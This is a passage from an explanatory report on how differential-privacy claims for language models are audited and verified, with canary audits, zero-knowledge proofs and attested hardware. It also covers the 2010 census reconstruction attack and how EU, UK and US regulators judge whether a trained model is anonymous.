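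Liu and Xiong (2025) point out in *UniAud* that clipping is another weak point. If a program clips the average gradient of a whole batch instead of each sequence's own gradient, one unusual sequence can dominate the average, and the noise is far too small to hide it.

Floating-point arithmetic causes a subtler problem. The theorem assumes that noise can take any value, but a computer stores only a limited set of numbers, with gaps between them. If the census office adds noise to a count of 523, the program may produce a result that it could never produce from 522. A reader who sees such a result knows for certain that Jessie is in the data, whatever ε the office announced. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that this attack worked on all four general-purpose differential privacy systems that were then public. The attack is probably harder to use against a language model, because the attacker sees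 only the weights left after thousands of noisy updates.

Developers may also leave out the privacy loss from trying several settings on the same confidential data. Simply adding the losses gives an upper limit of ε = 40 for picking the best of 20 models, each trained at ε = 2. The actual loss may be much lower, but a claim of ε = 2 would need its own proof. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, tuned the learning rate, clipping limit, batch size and noise for private runs on the Enron emails, but the guarantee they calculate covers only a single run. The omission made no difference there, because they deliberately used too little noise to protect anything.

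### An audit with 1,000 canaries

A privacy audit tests a stated ε by trying to guess which items were in the training data. If the stated ε is true, differential privacy limits how accurate those guesses can be, so guesses that exceed the limit prove it false.

In early audits, the auditor trained hundreds or thousands of models, put one canary into the data for half the runs, and guessed from each model whether the canary had been there. If the auditor correctly flags a share T of the models trained with the canary and wrongly flags a share F of the others, ε is at least ln(T/F), after an allowance for sampling error. Liu and Xiong calculate that even 1,000 trials, too many to be practical for a large language model, would show only that ε is at least 5.6 if every guess were correct.

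Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced the many runs with many canaries:

1. The auditor prepares 1,000 canaries, for instance invented web pages that each contain a random phone number.
2. For each canary, the auditor flips a fair coin to decide whether it goes into the training data.
3. The developer trains the model once, on the real data and the roughly 500 chosen canaries.
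4. The auditor scores every canary, for example by how well the model predicts it, and sorts the scores.
5. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries went in and the lowest-scoring ones stayed out. The auditor may decline to guess about those in the middle.
6. The auditor counts the correct guesses and converts the count into a lower bound on ε.

For the last step, suppose δ is 0. Each guess is then correct with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 88% at ε = 2. All the canaries share one model, so their scores may influence each other. But the coins are independent, and Steinke and colleagues prove that the 88% limit on each guess still holds for someone who already knows how the other coins fell. If the auditor makes r guesses and W of them are correct, then for any number v:

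Pr[W ≥ v] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε/(1 + e^ε)) ≥ v]

The right-hand side is the chance of at least v heads in r tosses of a biased coin. For δ above 0, the bound has an extra term of at most 2δ times the number of canaries. This term is negligible for a δ as small as VaultGemma's.

Suppose the auditor guesses about all 1,000 canaries and gets 600 right. At ε = 0.3, each guess is right at most 57% of the time, and the chance of 600 or more correct guesses is about 5%. At any smaller ε it is lower still. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 0.3. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

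| Correct guesses out of 1,000 | ε that would give this score on average | Lower bound on ε at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 550 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 600 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 750 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| 900 | 2.20 | 2.02 |
| 990 | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| 1,000 | no limit | 5.81 |

With 1,000 canaries, 600 correct guesses would refute a claim of ε = 0.1, and about 900 would refute VaultGemma's claim of ε = 2. No score could refute a claim of ε = 8, because a procedure that really had ε = 8 would allow a perfect score 71% of the time. To refute that claim, the auditor would have to guess about 8,900 canaries, all correctly.

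No score can confirm a claim. An auditor who gets 600 guesses right may be testing a procedure with ε = 0.3, or one with no privacy protection whose canaries were hard to detect. Better guesses can only raise the lower bound on ε. At 95% confidence, up to one in 20 audits of sound procedures may also produce a lower bound above the true ε.

Steinke and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier trained with a claimed ε of 4. An auditor who could see the weights after every step got a lower bound of 1.8 on ε. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

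Audits have found real errors. In the 2022 case study *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Florian Tramèr and co-authors tested an open-source program for private training and showed, with well over 99% confidence, that it did not satisfy its claimed guarantee.

### Better canaries

An auditor who sees only the finished model usually gets a much lower bound. Designing canaries that are easier to detect can raise it. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) start with 1,000 images as canaries and train a small ordinary network on a random half of them plus the normal data. They calculate how changing each pixel would affect the finished network's predictions, then adjust the pixels so that included canaries become easier to predict and excluded ones harder. After many rounds, they use the canaries to audit a larger network trained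 with differential privacy.

These are their results for the CIFAR-10 photographs, averaged over five runs. The auditor's task was to say which canary in each pair had gone into the training data:

| Claimed ε | From scratch, random canaries | From scratch, optimised canaries | Fine-tuning, random canaries | Fine-tuning, optimised canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 1.21 |
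| 4 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Optimised canaries nearly doubled the bound at a claimed ε of 8, but it was still far below 8. The highest bound in the main experiments was 1.48, on pictures of clothing, where random canaries gave 0.06.

An audit this weak can miss a serious mistake. Suppose a developer claims ε = 1 for a model trained from scratch, but an error in the noise has raised the true value to 8. Based on the table, the auditor would get a bound of about 0.73 and find nothing wrong. But the low bounds don't necessarily mean that the model leaks more than the audit detects, because the claimed ε allows for an attacker who sees every update.

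Mitchell and colleagues designed canaries for fine-tuned language models. A canary made of random tokens should be easy to detect because it is so unusual, but LoRA trains so few weights that the model may be unable to learn it. So they used Google's Gemma 3 to generate emails that could have come from an American energy company around 2000, and raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The results look roughly like emails but contain odd combinations of words. An auditor can make them without seeing any confidential data.

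Researchers fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the Enron emails, with 3,000 canaries in the data and another 3,000 held out as controls. When each canary appeared ten times, the synthetic ones were easier to detect than the alternatives, which included real emails, random tokens and templates filled with invented personal details.

A test with very little noise shows why this matters. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Gemma 3, with one billion parameters, using a noise multiplier of 1/256 and one copy of each canary. The calculated guarantee was a μ of about 13,000, or 572 on the more realistic assumption that training used each example five times. Neither figure offers any protection. Yet only some of the synthetic canaries gave an estimated μ above 1.35, the level at which a test can find 75% of members with 25% false positives. An auditor with any of the older types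 would have found no worrying leak. (These values of μ are estimates, unlike the 95% lower bounds in the tables.)

They also had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails, fine-tuned a second model on those emails, and looked for traces of the original canaries in the second model. They found many, though fewer than in the first model. So a developer who releases only synthetic text can still leak the original training data if the model that wrote the text was not trained privately. Mitchell and colleagues call a clean audit "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private, and also recommend formal methods.

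### Tighter bounds from the same guesses

An auditor can also learn more from the same set of guesses by using a tighter bound. Steinke and colleagues' bound is loose when δ is above 0, because it then includes a term that grows with the number of canaries. Xiang and colleagues show that at δ = 0.01, which is unusually large, the bound becomes useless beyond about 100 canaries.

Xiang and colleagues' method removes that term and takes better account of abstentions. If an auditor has a vast number of canaries but guesses about only the one with the most extreme score, that guess should almost always be right, so getting it right is little evidence about ε. The older calculation treats it like any other guess. The new method calculates how accurate the most confident guesses should be under a given guarantee, then compares the observed accuracy with that figure.

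In one example, an auditor makes 100 guesses and gets ten wrong. The new calculation refutes a claim of ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, but the older one does not. For simple procedures that add Gaussian noise to a list of numbers, the new lower bound comes close to the true ε when there are enough guesses. No earlier one-run method had achieved this for δ above 0. The new calculation also gave higher bounds than two earlier methods in every test on DP-SGD. But it still gives a weak bound when the guesses are poor, and on a real model they are often not much better than chance.

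Liu and Xiong separate whether the training program works correctly from how much a particular model leaks, two questions that audits often combine. To test the program, they replace the real data with an artificial task designed to make the canaries as detectable as possible without letting them interfere with one another. They report that one run gives bounds as high as those from the best audits that use thousands of runs, even though the auditor sees only the model's outputs. A developer could use this to check its code before an expensive training run. An outsider would still have to trust that the same code and settings produced the released model.

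### Auditing a model that already exists

All these audits need someone to choose at random, before training, which test examples to include. In principle an outsider could do that without the developer's help, by inventing 1,000 web pages, publishing a random half, and waiting for the next model. But the developer might never collect the pages, or might filter them out, and the outsider would see a low score without knowing why.

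Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, propose a method for auditing models that are already trained. The auditor collects texts known to be in the training data, such as old Wikipedia pages, and others known not to be, such as pages written after training ended. The auditor then uses the model to guess which texts were in the training data. Because nobody assigned the texts at random, the two groups may differ in date or subject, as in the badly matched membership benchmarks. A standard audit would then find a large ε even for a program that ignores its training data.

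To correct for this, the auditor estimates a propensity score for each text, which is the probability, judging by the text alone, that it was in the training data. Suppose one text's score is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and the model's output raises the auditor's confidence to 95%, or 19 to 1. The output has multiplied the odds by 19/9, which supports an ε of at least ln(19/9), or about 0.75, before any allowance for sampling error. Without the correction, the estimate would be at least ln 19, or about 2.9.

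Cebere and colleagues offer two corrections. The first adjusts each guess by its own propensity score, much as in this example. The second treats the difference between the groups as a separate leak and removes its total effect from the result. This is more cautious, but it can hide real leakage when the groups are very different. Both corrections depend on accurate propensity scores, so the method also allows for errors in estimating them.

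The corrections were tested on a simple noisy sum, an image classifier and a small GPT-2 model, with machine-generated text as the non-members for GPT-2. The uncorrected audits could give false lower bounds, while the bounds from the corrected audits remained valid and were often above zero. But the corrected audits need the two groups to overlap. If every member is older than every non-member and the date is obvious from the text, the propensity scores are close to 0 or 1 and the audit can show almost nothing.

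### What testing from outputs alone can prove

In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) ask whether an outsider could verify the guarantee if they could rerun the training procedure on any data as often as they liked, which is far more access than any audit of a large model allows. The outsider sees only the outputs. They must accept a procedure that satisfies the guarantee and reject one that misses it by more than a margin α, with a probability of at least two-thirds in each case.

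For δ = 0, they prove that no finite number of runs is enough, because violations can be very rare. A procedure that prints Jessie's record once in a trillion runs violates the guarantee completely, but a tester who runs it a billion times will almost certainly never see the record. However many runs the tester plans, someone could build a procedure that fails too rarely to be caught reliably.

For δ above 0, testing is possible but takes many runs of the procedure. Let n be the number of different outputs the procedure can produce, and α the error in δ that the test tolerates. Gilbert and McMillan prove, under a condition that limits ε to less than 0.69, that the tester needs at least about n runs on each dataset or 1/α² runs, whichever is larger. They also describe a tester that works for any ε, using a number of runs proportional to n(1 + e^(2ε))/α².

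If α is 10⁻⁸, then 1/α² is 10¹⁶. For a language model, n is the number of possible sets of weights, which is 2 to the power of 16 billion for a model with a billion 16-bit weights. The tester could reduce n to 2 by recording only one yes-or-no fact about each model. With VaultGemma's ε and a margin as small as its δ, checking that fact alone would still take more than 10²⁰ training runs.

Another of their theorems shows that if a tester needs only 100 runs on each dataset to catch any procedure that misses the guarantee by more than α, then for every such procedure there are two neighbouring datasets that an attacker could tell apart from 100 outputs. In the proof, the attacker has 100 outputs from one of the two datasets, produces 100 more from the first dataset, and gives both sets to the tester. The tester should accept if all the outputs came from the first dataset and reject if they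 came from different datasets. So a test that needs few runs can exist only for guarantees whose violations are easy to exploit, while strong guarantees are supposed to rule out much smaller leaks.

The link holds even if the developer fully describes the procedure, as long as the tester can't assume that the description is true. But a description does reduce the number of runs needed. For δ above 0, the number grows with the square root of n instead of n. For δ = 0, testing becomes possible if no output is too rare. Gilbert and McMillan conclude that either the tester has to accept a weaker guarantee or the developer has to reveal more.

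### What could confirm a guarantee

The simplest thing a developer can reveal is the code. A reviewer can check that the program samples at random, clips each sequence's gradient, never reuses a key and gives the privacy accountant the right numbers. Model size matters little, because much the same code can train small and large models. The reviewer would also need evidence that this version of the code produced the released weights.

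A shared library lets many people check the same code. Google's JAX-Privacy has been used to pretrain VaultGemma, which has a billion parameters, and to fine-tune models with several billion. Using a well-tested library prevents many errors, but it doesn't provide a machine-checked proof that the code is correct. Gilbert and McMillan list several tools that aim to produce such proofs from source code. Xiang and colleagues note that many existing program-analysis tools mainly handle algorithms with δ = 0, which excludes DP-SGD. No machine-checked proof of a complete training program for a large language model appears to be public.

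A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that can show what a program did without revealing the data. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code derived from the data that doesn't reveal it and that the developer can't change later. The developer then runs the computation and produces a proof that anyone with the right software can check against the commitment. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes two systems that apply this to differential privacy. VerDP proves that answers to database queries are correct and private. Confidential-DPproof proves that a developer trained a model with DP-SGD and the promised guarantee, and an auditor can check this proof without seeing the training data or the model.

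The difficulty is the size of the computation. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) explains that a proof of DP-SGD training is so large that Confidential-DPproof relies on an interactive exchange, in which the developer and the auditor send each other large amounts of data.

*zkDL* (2023) proves that ordinary training, without clipping or noise, was carried out correctly. For a network with 10 million parameters, the proof takes less than a second for each update on a batch of 64 examples. VaultGemma had 100 times as many parameters, and each of its batches held about 530 million tokens. If proving time grew in proportion to both, counting each token as an example, a single VaultGemma update could take about 26 years to prove on the same hardware, and its training took 100,000 updates. A developer could split the work among many machines, and proving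 time may grow more slowly with better methods.

Ten million parameters is probably no longer the record. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists VeriLoRA, a 2026 system for proving the fine-tuning of large language models. But fine-tuning is a much smaller job than pretraining, and proving that it was done correctly does not by itself prove differential privacy.

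Another way to reduce the verifier's work is to check only the end of each training phase instead of every step. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025), the developer proves that the gradient is below a set limit at the end of each phase. Large language models usually stop training well before their gradients come close to zero, so it isn't clear that this would work for them.

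A perfect proof of training would show that the developer used the committed data, but not that the privacy units were sensible or that the developer hadn't already tuned its settings on the same data. The auditor should also help to choose the random key that generates the noise. If the developer could choose it alone, it could try many keys and keep one whose noise hides very little.

Attested hardware requires more trust but far less computation than proving every calculation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, record a fingerprint of its code, and sign the record with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of a program experts have reviewed. The program runs as usual, so this approach seems more practical for large models. However, the outsider has to trust the manufacturer and assume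 nobody has tampered with the chips. A large training run would also need signed records from thousands of chips. Published figures for the largest model trained privately in this way are hard to find.

An outsider must also know that the model in use is the one whose training was verified. If the developer releases the weights, anyone can compare the weights' fingerprint with the one in the proof. Users of a chatbot can't do that, because they see only its answers. The survey also lists zkLLM and zkGPT, which produce proofs for a language model's outputs. With such a proof, a company could show that an answer came from the verified model without publishing the weights.

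## What have regulators and data holders accepted as proof?

The US Census Bureau is the best-known data holder to have replaced measured risk with a mathematical guarantee. US law forbids it to publish anything that would identify a person's answers, but doesn't prescribe a method, so the Bureau had to decide how much protection was enough. It adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after its own staff successfully attacked the 2010 tables.

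### The attack on the 2010 census

The attack, called database reconstruction, uses published tables to work out the individual records behind them. Suppose a block has three residents, and one table shows a girl aged 5 to 9, a woman aged 35 to 39 and a man aged 40 to 44. Another table gives the median age of the block's males as 41, so the only man is 41. If a third table counts two white residents and one Asian resident, and a fourth counts two white adults, then the girl is Asian. Together the tables come close to a list of the residents, even though each looks harmless alone. A computer can solve millions of such problems as systems of equations.

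John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, gave the results in a 2021 court declaration. His team used some of the 2010 tables to build a record of the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of each of the 308.7 million people counted. About 46% of these records matched a real one exactly, and 71% matched if the age could be off by a year. The team then linked the records to commercial databases that contained names. This attached names to 138 million records, and the names were correct for 52 million of them, or 17% of the population.

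The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the experiment had no control group. In a crowded block, a made-up person of a random age and sex will often match somebody. When they simulated this and gave every made-up person the block's most common race and ethnicity, about two in five records matched. Also, only 38% of the names in the experiment were right, so an attacker couldn't tell which ones to trust.

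The objection to the 46% figure is a good one. Abowd and several colleagues answered it in a later paper, *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*, by looking at people for whom guessing gives the wrong answer. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that every reconstructed record was correct. Those blocks included 3.4 million people who were unique in their block by age and sex and did not share its most common race and ethnicity. An attacker could infer their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy. The attacker would still need each person's name, address, age and sex, but could buy those from commercial databases.

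### A budget of 17

For the tables used to redraw voting districts, the Bureau set ε = 17.14 for data about people, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and a further 2.47 for data about housing. It had used a total ε of about 12 in a test release in April 2021, but raised the total after users complained that the small-area figures were too inaccurate.

At ε = 17.14, one person's record can make a result up to 28 million times as likely. By that measure the guarantee is almost empty, which is the critics' other main complaint. But the trade-off curve shows a real limit, though not a strict one. Anyone can work out the curve, because the Bureau used nearly Gaussian noise and published its settings. It corresponds to a μ of about 2.26, which means that someone trying to decide which of two equally likely versions of a person's record was in the data would be right at most about 87% of the time.

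The Bureau also published some figures without noise, including each state's population, which the constitution requires for dividing up seats in Congress. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025), in *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken (III)*, point out that on a strict reading this breaks the definition of differential privacy. They reject that reading, since no method can protect a number that the law requires an office to publish. They also argue that a guarantee means little until its owner has answered five questions, and that an organization can make a weak guarantee look strong by giving a good answer to one and a poor answer to another. Here are their questions applied to the census and to VaultGemma:

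| Question | 2020 census, data about people | VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible for protection? | Everyone in any possible census file | Any sequence in any possible corpus |
| Where does the protection extend? | Only between files with the same published totals | Between any two corpora |
| What is the unit? | One person's record | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| How is the change measured? | A variant of differential privacy suited to Gaussian noise | ε and δ |
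| How much change is allowed? | ε = 17.14, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | ε = 2, δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

VaultGemma's ε is far lower than the census's, but it covers a single training sequence rather than a person. Under the generic group bound, someone whose details appear in nine sequences gets an ε of 18 and a δ of about one in a thousand. That ε is slightly worse than the census gives each person, and the δ is far worse.

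Alabama sued to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy. In June 2021 three federal judges refused to block the method, mainly because Alabama could not yet show that it had harmed the state, so the court never decided whether the privacy guarantee was good enough.

The policy has since been reversed for reasons unrelated to any attack. Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reported in June that the Trump administration had ordered two statistical agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, to stop protecting privacy by adding noise to their figures. Census Bureau officials have conceded that the order will prevent them from publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. Georgetown University's Center for Children and Families,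 in *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), warns that the American Community Survey, which health researchers depend on, may shrink.

Without noise, a statistical office mostly has to withhold figures or make them less detailed. Bailie and colleagues note that swapping, the Bureau's main method in 2010, also adds artificial randomness to the tables. If the ban covers every method that adds randomness, the Bureau can't go back to swapping.

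### Release checks in secure research facilities

Some data holders already check trained models before releasing them. Researchers who need detailed health or tax records often have to analyse them on computers inside a secure facility, which in the UK is called a trusted research environment. Nothing leaves until staff have checked that it doesn't disclose personal information. For a table, a common rule of thumb is that every figure must be based on at least ten people. A trained model is harder to check because staff can't interpret its weights.

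The 2022 *GRAIMATTER Green Paper*, from a UK project led by Emily Jefferson, proposed rules for releasing trained models. Staff would first check the type of model, because some types contain raw records. A nearest-neighbour model keeps all its training examples and classifies a new patient by finding the most similar ones, so releasing the model means releasing the data. A support vector machine keeps some of its training examples.

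Staff can check other models by counting. A decision tree, for example, sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 90 or live in a certain district. If only one patient reaches the end of a branch, anyone who knows that patient's answers can read the diagnosis from the tree. Staff can require a minimum number of patients at the end of every branch, which is k-anonymity applied to a model. SACRO-ML, an open-source toolkit that grew out of the same line of work, does this count automatically. It also flags branches where every patient has the same diagnosis, which is the problem with the last three records in the salary table.

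Counting doesn't work for a neural network, so staff test it by attacking it. The researcher leaves them the training records and some records the model never saw, and the toolkit tests whether the model's outputs reveal which records it was trained on. If the researcher split the records at random, the two groups don't differ systematically in date or subject, which avoids the main flaw in membership benchmarks for language models. If the attack succeeds, the researcher can retrain with safer settings or differential privacy, or the facility can keep the model and let outsiders query it.

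For a neural network, these facilities therefore accept a failed attack as evidence, with its usual limits. But they are much better placed than anyone who tests a frontier model from outside. They have the data, the model and the training settings, they did not build the model, and they can refuse to release it. Their checks were designed for models trained on thousands or millions of records in fixed columns, and no equivalent gatekeeper exists for a model trained on the web.

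### When is a model anonymous under EU law?

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information, so it matters to developers whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. National authorities still had no common position in mid-2024. That July, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model stores no personal data, because its weights contain only fragments of words and the relationships between them.

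Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, to settle the matter. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the view that models are always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and a model isn't anonymous if someone can extract that data by reasonable means. A model built to give out personal data from its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous.

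For any other model, the developer has to show that the likelihood of two events is insignificant. The first is that someone extracts personal data directly from the model, including by using its probabilities. The second is that the model outputs personal data in response to queries, whether or not the user was trying to get them. Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. An authority should also consider people who were never meant to have the model, such as someone who steals the weights.

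This is a demanding test for a frontier model. A model that gave the plumber's number to one user in three would fail, even if it leaked nothing about anybody else. A low average extraction rate therefore can't show that a model passes, and neither can testing a sample, however large, that leaves out most of the training data.

The EDPB's list of what an authority may look at includes both formal guarantees and leakage tests. Authorities should examine how the developer chose and filtered its sources and, "crucially", whether it used effective privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy. They should also look at code reviews, any theoretical analysis of the model's resistance to attacks, and attack tests, including membership inference, extraction and reconstruction. The EDPB adds that passing a test against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.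 Filters on a chatbot's output count for less, because they may reduce leaks through queries but don't protect against someone who has the weights.

None of these elements is conclusive, whether present or absent. A developer could fail despite a small ε for every person, or could in principle pass without any formal guarantee. The decision depends on the case, and testing can be less strict for a model that only a company's employees can access than for one that anybody can download.

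The burden of proof is on the developer. Its documentation should ideally include the assumed attackers, the measures taken for each source of data, and reports on who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority can't confirm from this documentation that the measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance, regardless of how much the model leaks.

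Developers have a strong reason to try to show that a model is anonymous. The EDPB considers that if a company trained a model unlawfully on personal data but then made the model anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to running it, so the unlawful training should not affect its later use. The company would still be liable for the training itself.

### The same inference without the person's record

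The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted as a draft on 7 July, give much more detail on how to decide whether data of any kind, including AI models, are anonymous. The likelihood of identifying someone must be insignificant in reality, but need not be zero. Data count as anonymous if they meet three criteria: no unique combination of details isolates one person's record, nobody can link a record to the same person's record elsewhere, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about a person. Data that fail a criterion need further analysis and may still be anonymous.

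The inference criterion matters most for a language model, which has no rows to isolate. But any useful data let people infer something about somebody, a problem Dalenius ran into in 1977. In an EDPB example, a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. The bank can then infer that a new applicant is a bad risk, but this doesn't make the old records personal data about the applicant, who was never in them.

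The EDPB would ideally separate the two cases by tracing how someone arrived at the inference. Where that is impossible, as it usually is inside a neural network, the EDPB suggests comparing two releases. Let D be the original data and A(D) the release that a process A produces from it. Let D′ be D without any data about a man called John Smith. An inference about Smith comes from knowledge about people in general if it works in the same way on A(D′) as on A(D), and from his data if it works only on A(D).

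This is the counterfactual comparison behind differential privacy. For the plumber, A is the training run, and the tester would ask two models for the number, one trained with his data and one trained without it. If the first gives it to one user in three and the second to one in 10,000, the inference relies on his data.

The EDPB's version removes everything about a person, which for the plumber means his own page and all the directory listings. Differential privacy guarantees can be narrower. VaultGemma's guarantee covers the removal of one sequence at a time, and a per-user guarantee would still not cover what other people wrote about him.

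The EDPB also compares only the actual data with and without one person, as individual differential privacy does. It sets no numerical limit on the risk. At ε = 2 for each person, the risk that an attacker correctly guesses nine random digits would surely be insignificant. But the risk that an attacker learns whether someone is in the dataset may be significant if being in it reveals something about them, as in the EDPB's example of data on the members of a rowing club.

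Running the comparison as an experiment would be very expensive. For one person, the developer would have to retrain the model without that person's data, probably several times, because two runs on the same data also differ by chance. The draft requires the protection to work for everyone in the data. It need not be equally strong for all, but if it fails for some people and the developer can't separate their data from the rest, the whole dataset counts as personal. Nobody could repeat a frontier training run for each of hundreds of millions of people, but a valid proof of differential privacy covers all of them at once. The draft doesn't require such a proof, but the comparison could realistically be made only with one or with experiments on much smaller models.

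A successful attack on one person in a large dataset is enough to fail, but not every correct guess counts as a success. In another of the EDPB's examples, someone infers the salaries of a whole workforce and gets one right, but can't tell which. That doesn't count, because it doesn't let anyone treat that employee differently. By the same reasoning, some chatbot guesses that pair a correct number with the wrong name wouldn't count either. This reasoning is weaker for phone numbers than for salaries, because an attacker can check a phone number by calling it.

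Under the draft, the attackers to consider may include investigative journalists, foreign intelligence agencies and criminals. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would bother to attack, and expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper. As the law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the draft follows the EU's highest court in accepting that the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. A model might therefore be anonymous for a customer who can only query it, but not for someone who holds the weights.

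The EDPB calls it good practice to reassess anonymised data periodically, because attacks improve and more outside data become available. If the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, the data become personal again. Reassessment matters most for a model that was accepted because attacks on it failed, since a mathematical bound doesn't weaken as attacks improve. It has limited value, however, once the developer has published the weights.

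The consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 30 October 2026, and no final version appears to be public as of early December. The EDPB (2026) did not list them among the texts it adopted at its plenary on 11 November. The final version is meant to replace a 2014 opinion. The law may also change. The law firm SKW Schwarz notes that talks on the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, have touched on the definition of personal data.

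### A test case from search data

A recent decision about Google suggests that the authorities may accept less in practice. EU competition rules require Google's parent company to share search data with rival search engines after anonymising users' data. The chair of the EDPB commented on the European Commission's proposed measures for this sharing in a letter of 5 May 2026 (Talus, 2026).

According to Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, the European Data Protection Board called Google's click data highly unique but accepted anonymisation that relies partly on contracts with Google's rivals. The board's draft guidelines are stricter, allowing contract terms only as a complement to technical measures, because the parties can revise or ignore those terms.

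In Talus's letter, the EDPB stressed that the measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances, and asked the Commission to monitor their practical effect. A model developer could hardly rely on the same argument, because Google's rivals are a small number of identifiable companies, while terms of use that forbid extraction would have to bind everyone with an account or a copy of the weights.

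The EDPB's other draft from July, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), covers data collection. It recommends that developers avoid websites that structurally contain certain kinds of personal data, filter what they collect, and replace real data with synthetic or anonymised data where feasible. These measures reduce what a model can leak, but they do not bound the leakage.

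### Guidance on claims and on tests

US guidance has focused on how to interpret mathematical privacy guarantees. NIST began its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and published the final version in March 2025, even though President Trump had revoked the order that January.

The guidelines by Near and colleagues arrange the things a buyer should check as a pyramid and warn of specific hazards at each level. The top level is ε and the privacy unit, which vendors usually advertise. The middle covers whether the algorithm and code are correct, and the bottom covers how secure the raw data are and who may see them. Each level depends on those below it, so a small ε gives little protection if an employee can copy the training data.

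NIST's advice is for judging claims of differential privacy and doesn't require anyone to make one. NIST also describes a lack of standards as an obstacle to using the method. If a developer publishes no ε for its pretraining, as is normal for frontier models, a buyer has no such claim to evaluate.

European national authorities have put more weight on attacks. In July 2025, France's CNIL completed guidance on deciding whether the GDPR applies to a model. CNIL expects a provider that considers its model anonymous to document the analysis and, unless the risk is plainly insignificant, to try to extract personal data from the model. CNIL and three French partners also started the PANAME project that year to build a software library for such tests. A shared library would make developers' results easier to compare and save smaller developers from writing their own attacks.

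The UK's Information Commissioner recommends imagining a motivated intruder, a reasonably competent person who starts with no special knowledge and uses public sources. This resembles the intruder tests that statistical offices run. Such an intruder is weaker than the attackers in the EDPB's draft, and much weaker than the attacker in the definition of differential privacy, who knows every other record. The same model could therefore pass the UK test and fail the EDPB's, even if both regulators agreed on what it leaks.

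### Is there a certificate?

No public body appears to certify a limit on how much of its training data a model can leak, although several schemes could be mistaken for such a certification.

Under the GDPR, accredited bodies can award certification seals that last up to three years. These seals cover how an organization processes personal data, for example whether it has a legal basis and answers people's requests. A company could hold one for its training operations without anyone having calculated or measured what the finished model reveals. Similarly, auditors applying the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 certify a company's system for managing AI risks, including assigned responsibilities and regular reviews, but not the models themselves.

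The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers that sign the copyright chapter of its code of practice also promise safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing training content. That promise applies to what users see, so a developer can keep it with an output filter. It doesn't cover personal details.

An EU authority could in principle examine a developer's documents and accept that a particular model is anonymous, but none appears to have announced such a finding for a frontier model. Such a finding would be a legal judgement that leakage is insignificant given the attacks reasonably likely at the time, and later attacks could invalidate it.
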